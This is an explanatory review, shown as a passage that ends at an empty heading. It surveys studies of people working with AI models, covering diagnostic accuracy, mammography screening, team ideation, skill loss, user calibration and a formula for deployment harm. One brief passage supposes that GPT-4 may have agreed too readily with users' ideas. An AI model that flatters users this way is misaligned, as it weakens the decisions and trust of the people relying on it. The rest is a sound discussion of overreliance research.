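A doctor who sees the reasoning behind a diagnosis can look for mistakes in it instead of just accepting or rejecting the diagnosis. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether this helps. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and at least one scan. They randomly assigned each radiologist to work without AI or with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

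| Format of the advice | How often GPT-4 was right | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in percentage points | How often radiologists followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% (top of the list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% (top of the list) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

(The ranges in the last column are for wrong diagnoses with correct and incorrect explanations. Step-by-step reasoning never led from a correct explanation to a wrong diagnosis.)

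Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning improved the most. They beat those who saw only a diagnosis by 7.2 points, although the interval for that difference almost reaches zero (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors spot and correct the model's errors.

Their own figures give that explanation little support. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often when they saw the reasoning as when they saw only the diagnosis. GPT-4 was right in one more case out of 20 when it reasoned step by step, which could account for as much as 5 of the 7.2 points. The reasoning may also have persuaded radiologists to accept more of the correct advice. When the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. That analysis leaves out some of the cases where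 the advice mattered most, so it doesn't rule out a benefit.

When GPT-4 put a wrong diagnosis at the top of its list of five, radiologists chose it most of the time. This was surprising because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early, and a list might be expected to encourage that. GPT-4 was wrong in different cases in each format, so the errors in the lists may have been harder to recognise. Still, a hospital that adds a list of alternatives as a safeguard shouldn't assume that doctors will consider them.

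### Advice during a consultation

In the trials so far, doctors had all the facts in writing. In a real consultation, they have to ask for them, and a suggestion can change which questions they ask. Cusacovich and colleagues tested AI suggestions in 260 voice consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients played by GPT-4o. An AI assistant built on GPT-4o and a smaller version of that model listened to the conversation. In consultations chosen at random, the doctor could see the assistant's suggestions, which included possible diagnoses, brief reasons and questions to ask.

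Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. At least one was correct in 74.6% of consultations with visible suggestions and 62.3% of those without, a difference of 12.3 points (2.7 to 22.6). The diagnosis they put first was also correct more often (57% against 47.8%), but that difference could be due to chance. Consultations with visible suggestions took about 11% longer.

Unlike their counterparts in Goh and colleagues' trial, the doctors without suggestions weren't allowed to look anything up, so a reference book might have provided some of the same benefit. The cases were deliberately difficult. Someone from Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, co-wrote the study.

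To measure overreliance, the study had the assistant produce suggestions in every consultation, even when the doctor couldn't see them. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong and visible, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time. When the wrong suggestion was hidden, doctors still made the same mistake 38.8% of the time, presumably because the same symptoms misled them. Showing the suggestion therefore accounts for about 17 points of the 55.8, and even that difference could be chance (p = 0.09).

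Spitzer and colleagues didn't compare their figures with how often radiologists make the same mistakes without the advice, so some who seemed to follow wrong advice may have reached the same wrong diagnosis by themselves. A supervisor who finds the AI's mistake in a doctor's notes also can't tell whether the doctor followed the AI or made the same mistake independently.

Even the diagnosis studies published in 2026 used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. With a better model, doctors would do less harm by accepting its opinion too readily and more harm by dismissing it. The best order of work may therefore differ between GPT-4 and a current model.

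### Letting AI decide how many people look

Breast cancer screening can be arranged differently, so that radiologists don't have to decide when to consult the AI. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to normal screening or screening with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. The AI was a specialised program for reading mammograms, not a language model.

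The program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, so the program never cleared a woman by itself. The radiologists could see the score, and the program also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
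| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Mammogram screening with AI detected a larger share of cancers without more false alarms. It also reduced the number of readings by 44%, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women*. Reading 100 mammograms twice takes 200 readings, and 44% fewer is 112, so radiologists must have read only about 12 of every 100 mammograms twice. In software, by contrast, AI has often given colleagues more work to review.

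The difference in cancers found between screenings could be due to chance, because the ratio of the two rates is 0.88 with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18, which includes 1. The trial was designed to check that AI didn't make this rate much worse, and the result met that standard.

AI increased the number of cancers detected by more than it reduced the number missed. The published rates imply that screening detected about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it, but only about 11 fewer cancers turned up between screenings in the AI group. Most of the 80 or so extra cancers would therefore probably have been found at a later screening, or perhaps never if they grew slowly enough. Finding a cancer years earlier could save a life if it is dangerous, but leads to unnecessary treatment if it is harmless. The improvement was in invasive cancers rather than those that hadn't yet spread into nearby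 tissue, so the extra cancers are less likely to have been mostly harmless.

Because the trial assigned women at random, it is strong evidence that the whole arrangement worked better than two radiologists, but it can't show which part was responsible. The improvement may have come from having two people read the riskiest mammograms with a warning, or from the marks on suspicious areas. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain points out that the trial also covered only one country, one AI program and one type of mammography machine, and that the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

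*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* shows more directly how the arrangement changes the results. It describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's results. If the AI scored a mammogram high enough, radiologists met to discuss it even if neither original reader had flagged it. Researchers could then count how many cancers each combination of readers would have found in the same women.

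| Readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| AI only | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

The AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists did, but adding it to them raised the total by 8%, so it must have found some cancers that both radiologists missed. In the diagnosis trials, by contrast, doctors with GPT-4 never scored higher than GPT-4 alone. One likely reason is that readers in ScreenTrustCAD gave their answers before they could influence one another, and any one of them could trigger a discussion. A doctor who chats with GPT-4 can lead both of them to the same mistake. However, nobody randomly assigned readers to work independently or together, and interpreting a mammogram differs greatly from diagnosing a patient from a written history. The table also leaves out false alarms, which extra readers would tend to increase.

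### Working alone or with a colleague

How much AI helps may also depend on how many people are working on the task. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in June 2026, describes an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Between May and July 2024, 791 employees spent a day developing proposals for their own business units, such as new products or packaging. They were randomly assigned to work alone or in a pair, with or without AI (GPT-4, or GPT-4o in the July session). Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts who didn't know how each proposal had been produced rated its quality.

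| | Average quality, in standard deviations above one person without AI | Share of proposals in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% |

On average, one person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. AI raised the quality of individual work by 0.37 standard deviations but that of paired work by only about 0.15, an increase that could be due to chance. An employee who normally works alone could therefore find the model much more helpful than one who always has a colleague to consult. The evidence for this difference is suggestive. If AI helped both groups equally, the chance of a gap at least this large would be about one in six, according to a rough calculation from the published results.

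Without AI, research and development staff tended to propose technical solutions, and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. With AI, that difference disappeared, even among people working alone. The model seems to have supplied some of what a colleague from the other department would have added, which may explain why a model and a second person can partly replace each other.

A company that wants a few outstanding ideas rather than a higher average may still do best with pairs of people using AI. These pairs were about two and a half times as likely as people working alone without AI to produce a proposal in the top tenth. They also did better than people working alone with AI, though that difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

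AI helped people come up with ideas more than it helped them choose one. Everyone wrote down five ideas, then picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with roughly 37% for people with AI. Those with AI still ended up with better proposals because their initial ideas were better. The gap between the best and worst ideas was similar in every group, so AI doesn't seem to have made the choice harder by making the ideas closer in quality.

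The researchers suggest that the model may have agreed too readily with whatever people proposed, or that people may have understood ideas less well when they hadn't thought of them themselves. The experiment didn't test either explanation, and some participants may not have used AI to choose between ideas. A useful next test would have people generate ideas with AI, then choose which to pursue with a colleague and without AI.

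Prompting advice doesn't seem to have made much difference. Everyone with AI had an hour of training and a list of recommended prompts. Only 38% used those prompts, and the others did equally well. But people chose whether to use them, so this isn't a fair test of how well the prompts worked.

The experiment was limited to a one-day remote workshop, and most of the paired employees barely knew each other, so it can't show how an established team would adapt. The experts rated the proposals without Procter & Gamble having to put them on sale. They may also have responded to detail, since proposals written by one person with AI were more than twice as long as those written without it. But among proposals written without AI, longer ones didn't receive better ratings.

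### Correcting the model along the way

A user can check a long piece of work at the end or correct it as it develops. This choice can greatly affect the result, even if the model is equally good at every step. Suppose the model succeeds at each step 80% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If the user checks every step and has the model retry once after a mistake, the chance of success at each step rises to 96% (1 − 0.2 × 0.2).

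| Steps in the task | No correction | A check and one retry at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 96% |
| 5 | 33% | 82% |
| 10 | 11% | 66% |

The example assumes that the user notices every mistake and that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. Under those conditions, correction matters more as tasks get longer, because it gives mistakes less chance to build up.

Usage data from Claude show a similar pattern. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, January 2026) compared a million conversations on Claude's chat service with a million automated requests that customers' software sent to Claude. Both samples came from one week in November 2025, before the release of Claude Opus 4.5. Claude judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person without AI.

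Claude succeeded in 67% of conversations and 49% of automated requests, even though the tasks in conversations were longer on average (3.1 hours of human work against 1.7). For automated requests, success fell from around 60% on tasks of less than an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more, and a straight line through the data reaches 50% at 3.5 hours. In conversations, success fell much more slowly, and a similar line would reach 50% at about 19 hours. That figure lies beyond the data, so it is better evidence that success declines slowly than that Claude would succeed on half of 19-hour tasks.

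Anthropic suggests that conversations let users break a long task into smaller steps and correct Claude after each one. In the simulations by Laban and colleagues, conversations made results worse, but the simulated user never pointed out a mistake. A conversation can help when the user corrects the model's work, even though it can hurt when the user is filling in details left out of the original request.

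The two samples differ in other ways too. Each automated request is a single message and reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, so Claude may have judged one step of an unfinished job. Businesses mostly automate tasks such as fixing code and processing documents, while people use conversations for a much wider mix of tasks, including coursework and personal questions. The format may also affect how Claude judges success, since automated requests lack evidence such as a user saying thank you.

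Most importantly, users choose which tasks to bring to each format. Someone who expects a task to need corrections will probably open a conversation, and someone who expects Claude to fail may not ask at all. Both choices affect the success rates, so the gap between 3.5 and 19 hours doesn't measure how much correction helps. Only an experiment that randomly assigned the same tasks to each format could measure that.

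## Whether experience makes judgments more accurate

Correcting a model at every step only works if the user can tell when it has gone wrong. Experienced users such as Ewerlöf and Avdi still disagree about how reliable agents are, although we might expect practice to make people better at spotting errors and bring their views closer together.

Practice improves people's estimates only if they see enough cases, find out which ones went wrong, know how the work would have gone otherwise, and deal with the same model throughout. Weather forecasters come close to meeting these conditions because they make a new forecast every day and learn by the next evening whether it rained. People who use AI at work rarely get such clear feedback.

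### How many cases a user needs

Suppose a model errs independently on 10% of tasks, and 100 people in an office each use it for 20 tasks and notice every error. About 12 of them would see no errors (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), and about 13 would see four or more. People in the same office could therefore truthfully report error rates ranging from zero to at least one in five.

A perfect record over 20 tasks is weak evidence that a model is reliable, because a model with an error rate of 14% would still produce one about 5% of the time. To rule out an error rate of 1% with the same confidence, a user would need about 300 tasks in a row without an error.

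Someone who uses AI every day may reach 300 tasks within a few months, but the tasks will be of many kinds. A lawyer who gives a model 400 tasks a year, spread evenly over 20 kinds of work, sees each kind only 20 times. The lawyer will know the overall error rate fairly well, but has to decide whether to trust the model for each kind of work, where the 12% and 13% from the office apply again.

Users also tend to stop trying a model on tasks where it has disappointed them. If people give up on a kind of task after the model fails at least twice in the first five attempts, and the true error rate is 10%, about 8% of users will give up. They will remember a failure rate of 40% or more and never see the successes that would have corrected it. Users whose first attempts go well will continue and eventually encounter the errors. Unjustified distrust can therefore last longer than unjustified trust,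 at least where errors are easy to see.

Surveys of experienced users tend to miss people who stopped using AI. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. Of the 158 who qualified the first time, 95 completed both surveys, and their views of their own productivity were consistently positive. But only people who were currently using an AI assistant could take part, so the comparison excluded anyone who had abandoned the tools by April 2025, and such exclusions can raise a group's average opinion even if nobody's opinion changes.

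### Errors that users don't see

More cases help only if users find out which ones went wrong. What they see is

observed error rate = actual error rate × share of errors noticed

If a model makes errors on 10% of tasks, a user who notices 90% of the errors sees an error rate of 9%, and a user who notices 30% sees a rate of 3%. After a thousand tasks each, both will be more confident in their estimates, but they will disagree as much as before.

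Nearly everyone misses certain errors. In a study by Ma and colleagues, professionals built a model of staff departures, and none of the 11 whose work contained label leakage noticed it. Other errors show up long after the task, such as a badly worded contract clause that matters only if the parties end up in a dispute.

Seeing an AI's answer may also make people less likely to admit that they don't know. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), a theoretical paper on how expertise develops, describes an experiment in which AI advice appeared automatically. People suspended judgment 35% of the time without AI and 1% of the time with it. Rewarding accuracy made them suspend judgment more often, but still far less than without AI. People who accept the advice have less reason to look the answer up, so they may not discover that the model was wrong. The researchers chose questions on which the advice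 was almost always wrong, so the experiment can't show how people behave with a model that is usually right.

Even a user who spots an error often can't tell what to conclude about the model, because they don't know what would have happened without the AI. In the Spanish consultation trial, doctors often made the same mistakes as the AI when its suggestions were hidden from them. A doctor who sees the AI make such a mistake may think worse of it, without knowing that many colleagues would have made the same one. Developers in METR's early-2025 trial misjudged how much time AI saved them because they, too, didn't know how long the work would have taken without it.

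### Models that change

Experience with one model is only a rough guide to the next. Suppose someone gives an old model 200 tasks and sees 40 errors, a rate of 20%. They then give a new model 50 tasks and see two errors, which matches its true error rate of 4%. If they judge AI by all 250 tasks, they will estimate an error rate of 17% (42 of 250), about four times the new model's true rate. If they count only the new model's tasks, they have just 50 cases, again spread over many kinds of work. Users who switch models every few months therefore have to rely on either outdated evidence or a small sample.

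Users may not know that a tool has changed. The patent lawyers in Autor and colleagues' trial (described below) worked with one drafting tool for three months. *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of the trial, reports that the developers updated the tool several times during the study and switched its standard chat model to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Guessing from one task to another

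Nobody can try a model on every kind of task, so people infer how it will do on new tasks from the ones they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of such inferences across 79 kinds of task. They showed participants a question, told them whether it had been answered correctly, and asked how this changed their expectations of a correct answer to a different question.

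The inferences followed consistent patterns, but models' actual abilities often didn't fit them. We can safely assume that a colleague who can explain a difficult theorem can also do simple sums, but not that a model with a jagged frontier can. The researchers then examined how well models did on the questions people would choose to give them. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on those questions than weaker ones.

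A better model can have a lower success rate because its successes lead people to trust it with harder tasks. Suppose people give a weak model 40 easy tasks and it gets 38 right, or 95%. A stronger model gets 39 of the same 40 right, so people also give it 60 harder tasks, and it gets 48 of those right. It has done far more useful work than the weak model, but its overall success rate is 87%, and its users have seen 13 failures instead of two.

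Wiles and colleagues tested more directly whether use improves these guesses. In their data science experiment with consultants, they asked participants to predict which problems GPT-4 could solve. After the experiment, those who had used ChatGPT predicted less accurately than those who had worked without it, and were more overconfident about what it could do.

One likely reason for the consultants' overconfidence is the sample of tasks they had seen. On those tasks, the consultants with AI access beat the others by 17 to 49 percentage points. People who have only seen AI help with difficult work might well overestimate it. The consultants also had only a short training session and two tasks of up to 90 minutes each, so the result covers a few hours of use and doesn't show that people are still overconfident after a year.

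### Explanations that inspire too much confidence

Users also judge individual answers by how they are written. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025), people read models' answers with explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They overestimated the models' accuracy when they saw the usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers reworded the explanations to express the model's confidence, people's estimates became more accurate.

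Users can't learn to discount long explanations unless they find out which answers were wrong. Fluent writing is similarly hard to learn to discount, as the coherent but wrong recommendations in the Boston Consulting Group experiment showed.

Both the generalization and the confidence experiments used models that are several generations old. Ma and colleagues found a similar mismatch with the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. People who already trusted AI were more confident but did no better. The remedy that Steyvers and colleagues tested depends on the model's ability to identify which of its answers might be wrong, and Rabanser and colleagues found no improvement in this ability on one of their two benchmarks.

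### Whether using AI weakens the ability to check it

The share of errors that a user notices, treated so far as fixed, depends on how well they understand the work. Using AI may change that understanding.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 52 developers, most of whom had at least seven years of coding experience. None had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it, such as writing a timer that keeps printing while other functions run. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas behind the library, reading code and finding errors.

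Developers who had an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz and those without one averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap was widest on finding errors, the skill that someone checking AI-written code needs most. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some people spent over 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them alone.

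The results varied greatly with how people used the assistant, which Shen and Tamkin worked out from screen recordings.

| How developers used AI | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then made sure they understood it | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Handed over all the coding | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
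| Handed over more and more as they went on | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 24% | 31 minutes |

Only 26 people had AI, so each row of the table covers just a few of them. They also chose their own approach, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The table is a good reason to test whether asking for explanations protects learning, but it can't show that it does. The main comparison is more reliable because Shen and Tamkin assigned AI at random, although the group without AI may have started with slightly more knowledge. Six of its members had perfect scores on an earlier quiz about this style of programming, compared with three in the AI group. Participants were also told to finish as fast as possible, which people learning a new tool at work may not be.

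### Understanding one's own code

A developer who doesn't care about learning a library might still need to understand the program they are responsible for. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 54 computer science students, who built a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. Half of them, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their code directly. The rest had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

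Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code, such as what a function did or which of two snippets was in their program. The agent also hid differences in skill. Students who knew more about web programming produced better games with the chatbot, but nearly everyone did well with the agent.

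The students then had to add features with only the chatbot to help. If anything, those who had started with the agent did slightly better, because they were extending a more complete game. Balepur and colleagues report that among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had started with the agent did worse. That comparison is less reliable than the others because the agent affected how good the first version was, so a student who did well with the chatbot was probably more able than one who did equally well with the agent.

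Most students put little effort into directing or reviewing the agent. About 79% of their prompts copied the task's requirements, and most accepted all of its changes at once or simply sent the next prompt. The few who approved changes file by file understood more, but they also knew more to begin with, and they still understood less than the average chatbot user. (One student rarely reviewed the changes despite expecting this to be harmful in the long run.)

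The students had some sense of how well they understood the code. Those who used the agent reported understanding less, and the students' reports correlated with their actual scores. The students still preferred the agent. Even those who had used the chatbot rated their wish for an agent next time at 3.9 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for another chatbot. People can therefore know that they are poorly placed to check the code and still choose to go ahead.

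Wiles and colleagues found no gain or loss of knowledge among consultants who had used ChatGPT. These consultants did no better than the others when answering technical questions without it, even though they had just produced much better work on similar topics.

If understanding declines with use, errors become harder to notice, and a user's opinion of the model could improve more than the model does. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 10% to 8% while the share of errors the user notices falls from 60% to 30%. The rate of errors the user sees then falls from 6% to 2.4%, so the user believes errors have fallen by 60% when they have fallen by only 20%. This is conjecture, because none of these studies followed people long enough to test it. A coding session of about an hour can show that people learned less from it, but not that they lost skills they already had.

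### Three months of patent drafting

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) studied experienced professionals for much longer. Between May 2025 and February 2026, patent lawyers at 11 US firms worked with or without an unreleased writing tool from Google. They drafted part of a patent application after about 10 days and again after about 90, and only the AI group could use the tool. At 90 days, everyone also reviewed a flawed draft without AI. Lawyers from a separate firm graded the work without knowing who had used the tool.

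For the review, the lawyers had to correct an AI-generated patent application full of errors. *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* explains that patent lawyers watch for words such as "must" and "essential", which can needlessly narrow what a patent protects. The task therefore comes close to testing whether people who use AI become better at finding faults in AI-written text.

AI raised the quality of drafts by 0.34 standard deviations at 10 days and 0.38 at 90 days, with larger gains for juniors (lawyers with less than seven years of experience). In the review without AI, senior lawyers who had been using the tool scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who hadn't. Juniors showed no average gain, and their scores were more spread out. In *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, Autor told Lichtenberg (2026) that only people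 with "foundational mental models" had improved their underlying skills.

Many of the lawyers did not finish.

| | With AI | Without AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly assigned | 90 | 43 | 133 |
| Completed the draft at 10 days | 70 | 35 | 105 |
| Completed the draft at 90 days | 67 | 31 | 98 |
| Completed the review without AI | 62 | 29 | 91 |

By the final task, 42 of the 133 lawyers (32%) had dropped out. The two groups lost almost the same share (31% with AI and 33% without), but different kinds of people may have left each group. For example, lawyers who disliked the tool might have left the AI group, while those too busy to do the extra work by hand might have left the other.

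A bigger problem is that only 24 juniors completed the review, 17 with AI and seven without. A rough calculation gives a margin of error of about 0.9 standard deviations, so the juniors could have gained or lost as much as the seniors gained. Seven people are also too few to show reliably that AI made scores more spread out. By the same calculation, the seniors' gain of 0.45 has a margin of about 0.5, though the researchers' own analysis may be more precise. The trial is decent evidence that three months with AI didn't damage senior lawyers' judgment and may have improved it, but weak evidence that juniors learned less.

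The trial's plan also seems to have changed. Its registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, describes lawyers critiquing drafts twice, three months apart. The reported results include only one review without AI, at the end, so they compare different lawyers and can't show how much any lawyer improved. Google paid for the study and employs six of its seven authors.

*The Capability Transfer* offers a reason why juniors might lose out over a longer period. Suppose a junior lawyer words a clause correctly 70% of the time and the AI does so 90%. Accepting the AI's wording is the better choice for every clause, but a junior who always accepts it gets no practice. Years later, when they have to catch the 10% that the AI gets wrong, they may not know how. A senior lawyer had that practice before the tool existed. Three months is too short to test this idea.

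### The case that users do learn

The senior lawyers are also among the better evidence that experienced users learn to judge AI. They may have improved at patent law in general, or they may have learned the common errors in AI drafts from three months of working with them. Either would help them decide when to rely on the tool. *Coach not crutch* (2025) likewise argues that AI assistance can improve people's skills rather than hinder them.

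Users can apparently learn which kinds of task suit a model. In a trial by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), law students used GPT-4 for legal work and correctly predicted which tasks it would help with most, according to Legal Futures' *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds*. The consultants, by contrast, became worse at predicting what ChatGPT could do. The results may differ because the students were judging tasks in their own field, while the consultants were predicting the answers to particular problems in a field that most of them didn't know. Ranking a few familiar kinds of work is also easier than predicting which answers will be wrong.

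Developers behave as if they have learned something similar. Many developers in METR's second trial held back tasks from the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI, and Anthropic's engineers tend to give AI work that they can easily check. The engineers in Vella and Blincoe's study reported that their effort had moved from writing code to checking it, with a modest further shift over the six months. They may have learned that the output needs checking, or they may just have had less code to write, since 82% said they spent less time writing it. None of these studies tested how well the model would have done on the tasks users kept for themselves.

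Users should also find it easier to learn how reliable a model is on tasks where its results are consistent than on tasks where they vary from run to run. GPT-6 Astra's results, for example, were consistent on computer tasks but varied on difficult programming work.

How much experience leads users to agree depends a great deal on their work. A web designer can learn within a week that an agent is bad at a certain kind of page layout, because the page looks wrong. An accountant whose agent puts one invoice in 500 in the wrong tax year may use it for a long time without noticing, and will probably learn about the problem from an auditor.

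## What this means for assessing deployment risk

Deployment risk is the likelihood and severity of harm when particular people use a model in a particular setting. Companies and regulators often start by testing the model alone, which is quick and easy to repeat. Such a test leaves out what people tell the model and what they do with its answers. Doctors using GPT-4, for example, scored well below GPT-4 by itself. A larger trial has since tested people without medical training, who are less able to tell when a chatbot's advice is wrong.

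### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 1,298 UK adults, run between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill in everyday life, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. For each scenario, they agreed on the best of five next steps, which ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering.

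Participants imagined they were the patient in a scenario, chose a next step and named the medical conditions that had influenced their choice. Three groups each had a different chatbot, and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

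| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Named a relevant condition** | | | |
| Model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| **Chose the best next step** | | | |
| Model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant with the model | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

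People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that chatbot users had (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that they named one in roughly 46% of cases. Chatbots made no significant difference to the next step people chose. Across all four groups, 43% of those choices were right, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

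On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they were given the whole scenario, but in only 69% of their conversations with participants. Bean and colleagues read 30 of these conversations to find out why. In 16, the user's first message left out important details, and in nine of those the user never added any. Two people with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to get emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

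An even larger drop came after the chatbot had named a relevant condition, with the figure falling from 69% to less than 35% in participants' final answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those suggestions were right. Of the conditions participants listed, 39% were right, which is little better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. One participant explained that the AI had "seemed pretty confident".

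The scoring probably exaggerates the gap between the models and the people using them. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, with no penalty for wrong ones, which favored longer lists. Participants named only 1.3 conditions on average, and a model will often name more. The choice of next step is a fairer comparison because everyone had to pick one option. On that measure, the models averaged 56% and the people using them less than 44%, though for Llama 3 the difference could be due to chance. The participants also weren't ill. A real patient can describe their pain in more detail than a script does, but may be too frightened to think clearly.

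The models are now several generations old. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether real users would benefit.

The trial also suggests that testing models without users may not show which one to choose. Command R+ was the worst of the three at naming conditions by itself. In conversation it named them most often, but its users named the fewest on average. Some of these differences may be due to chance.

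### A formula for harm

A simple formula shows what a test of the model alone leaves out:

harm = number of uses × error rate × share of errors missed × severity

Suppose an organisation uses a model 10,000 times and it makes 200 errors, a rate of 2%. Expert users who miss 10% of errors would let 20 through, while novices who miss 60% would let 120 through. If each missed error costs £500 to fix, the same model causes £10,000 of harm among experts and £60,000 among novices. To reduce the harm among novices to the experts' level by improving only the model, its developers would have to cut the error rate from 2% to about 0.3%.

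Testing a model alone measures only its error rate on the requests in the test. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, the models failed to name a relevant condition in about 5% of cases when given the full scenario, but in about 31% of conversations with users.

The parts of the formula can also affect each other. If a better model makes errors 1% of the time, but the experts come to trust it and start missing 30% of those errors, 30 errors get through instead of 20. If the experts also use the model twice as much because it is better, 60 get through.

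Multiplying by an average severity assumes that users are equally likely to miss serious and trivial errors. Suppose that 190 of the 200 errors cost £10 each and the other ten cost £10,000 each. Experts who miss 10% of both kinds let through errors costing £10,190. If the 20 errors they miss include all ten serious ones, the cost is £100,100, although they still catch 90% of errors.

The formula also needs a comparison with what would happen without the model. If novices working by hand would make 150 uncaught errors in the same 10,000 tasks, letting them use the model prevents 30. In the medical advice trial, people without a chatbot chose the wrong next step more than half the time. A chatbot could give a lot of bad advice and still improve on that, but using one didn't improve people's choices in the trial.

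### What an assessor should vary

Suppose a bank wants its advisers to use a model for questions about mortgage rules. If only senior advisers test it, the bank will learn how many errors get past experts, but not how many get past the new recruits who will probably use it most. Testers should therefore come from each group that will have access. The bank should also report results separately for routine and unusual questions, and compare workflows, for example by having some advisers write down their own answer before they see the model's.

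Two kinds of adviser, two kinds of question and two workflows make eight combinations. The medical advice trial collected about 60 answers per chatbot for each scenario. With 60 answers, a measured success rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The bank would need 480 answers for even that precision in all eight combinations, so it should concentrate on the differences that could change its decision. If only senior advisers will actually have access, it doesn't need to test recruits.

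The assessor should report the error rate and the share of errors missed separately. If too many errors get through because the model makes too many, the bank needs a better model. If they get through because advisers don't notice them, it may do better to change the workflow. The assessor should also report how much users differ. An average miss rate of 60% could mean that everyone misses about 60% of errors, or that half of the users miss 20% and the other half miss all of them. Measuring how consistent the model is from run to run would help show whether an error is likely to recur.

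Assessors also learn little about rare disasters from averages. If a trial has 1,000 uses and none ends in disaster, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 30 disasters in 10,000 uses. Assessors have to look for these cases, for example by testing the model with unusual requests, conflicting documents or users who are in a hurry. Such tests can show that a disaster is possible and what leads to it, but not how often it will happen in ordinary use.

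### Effects that change with use

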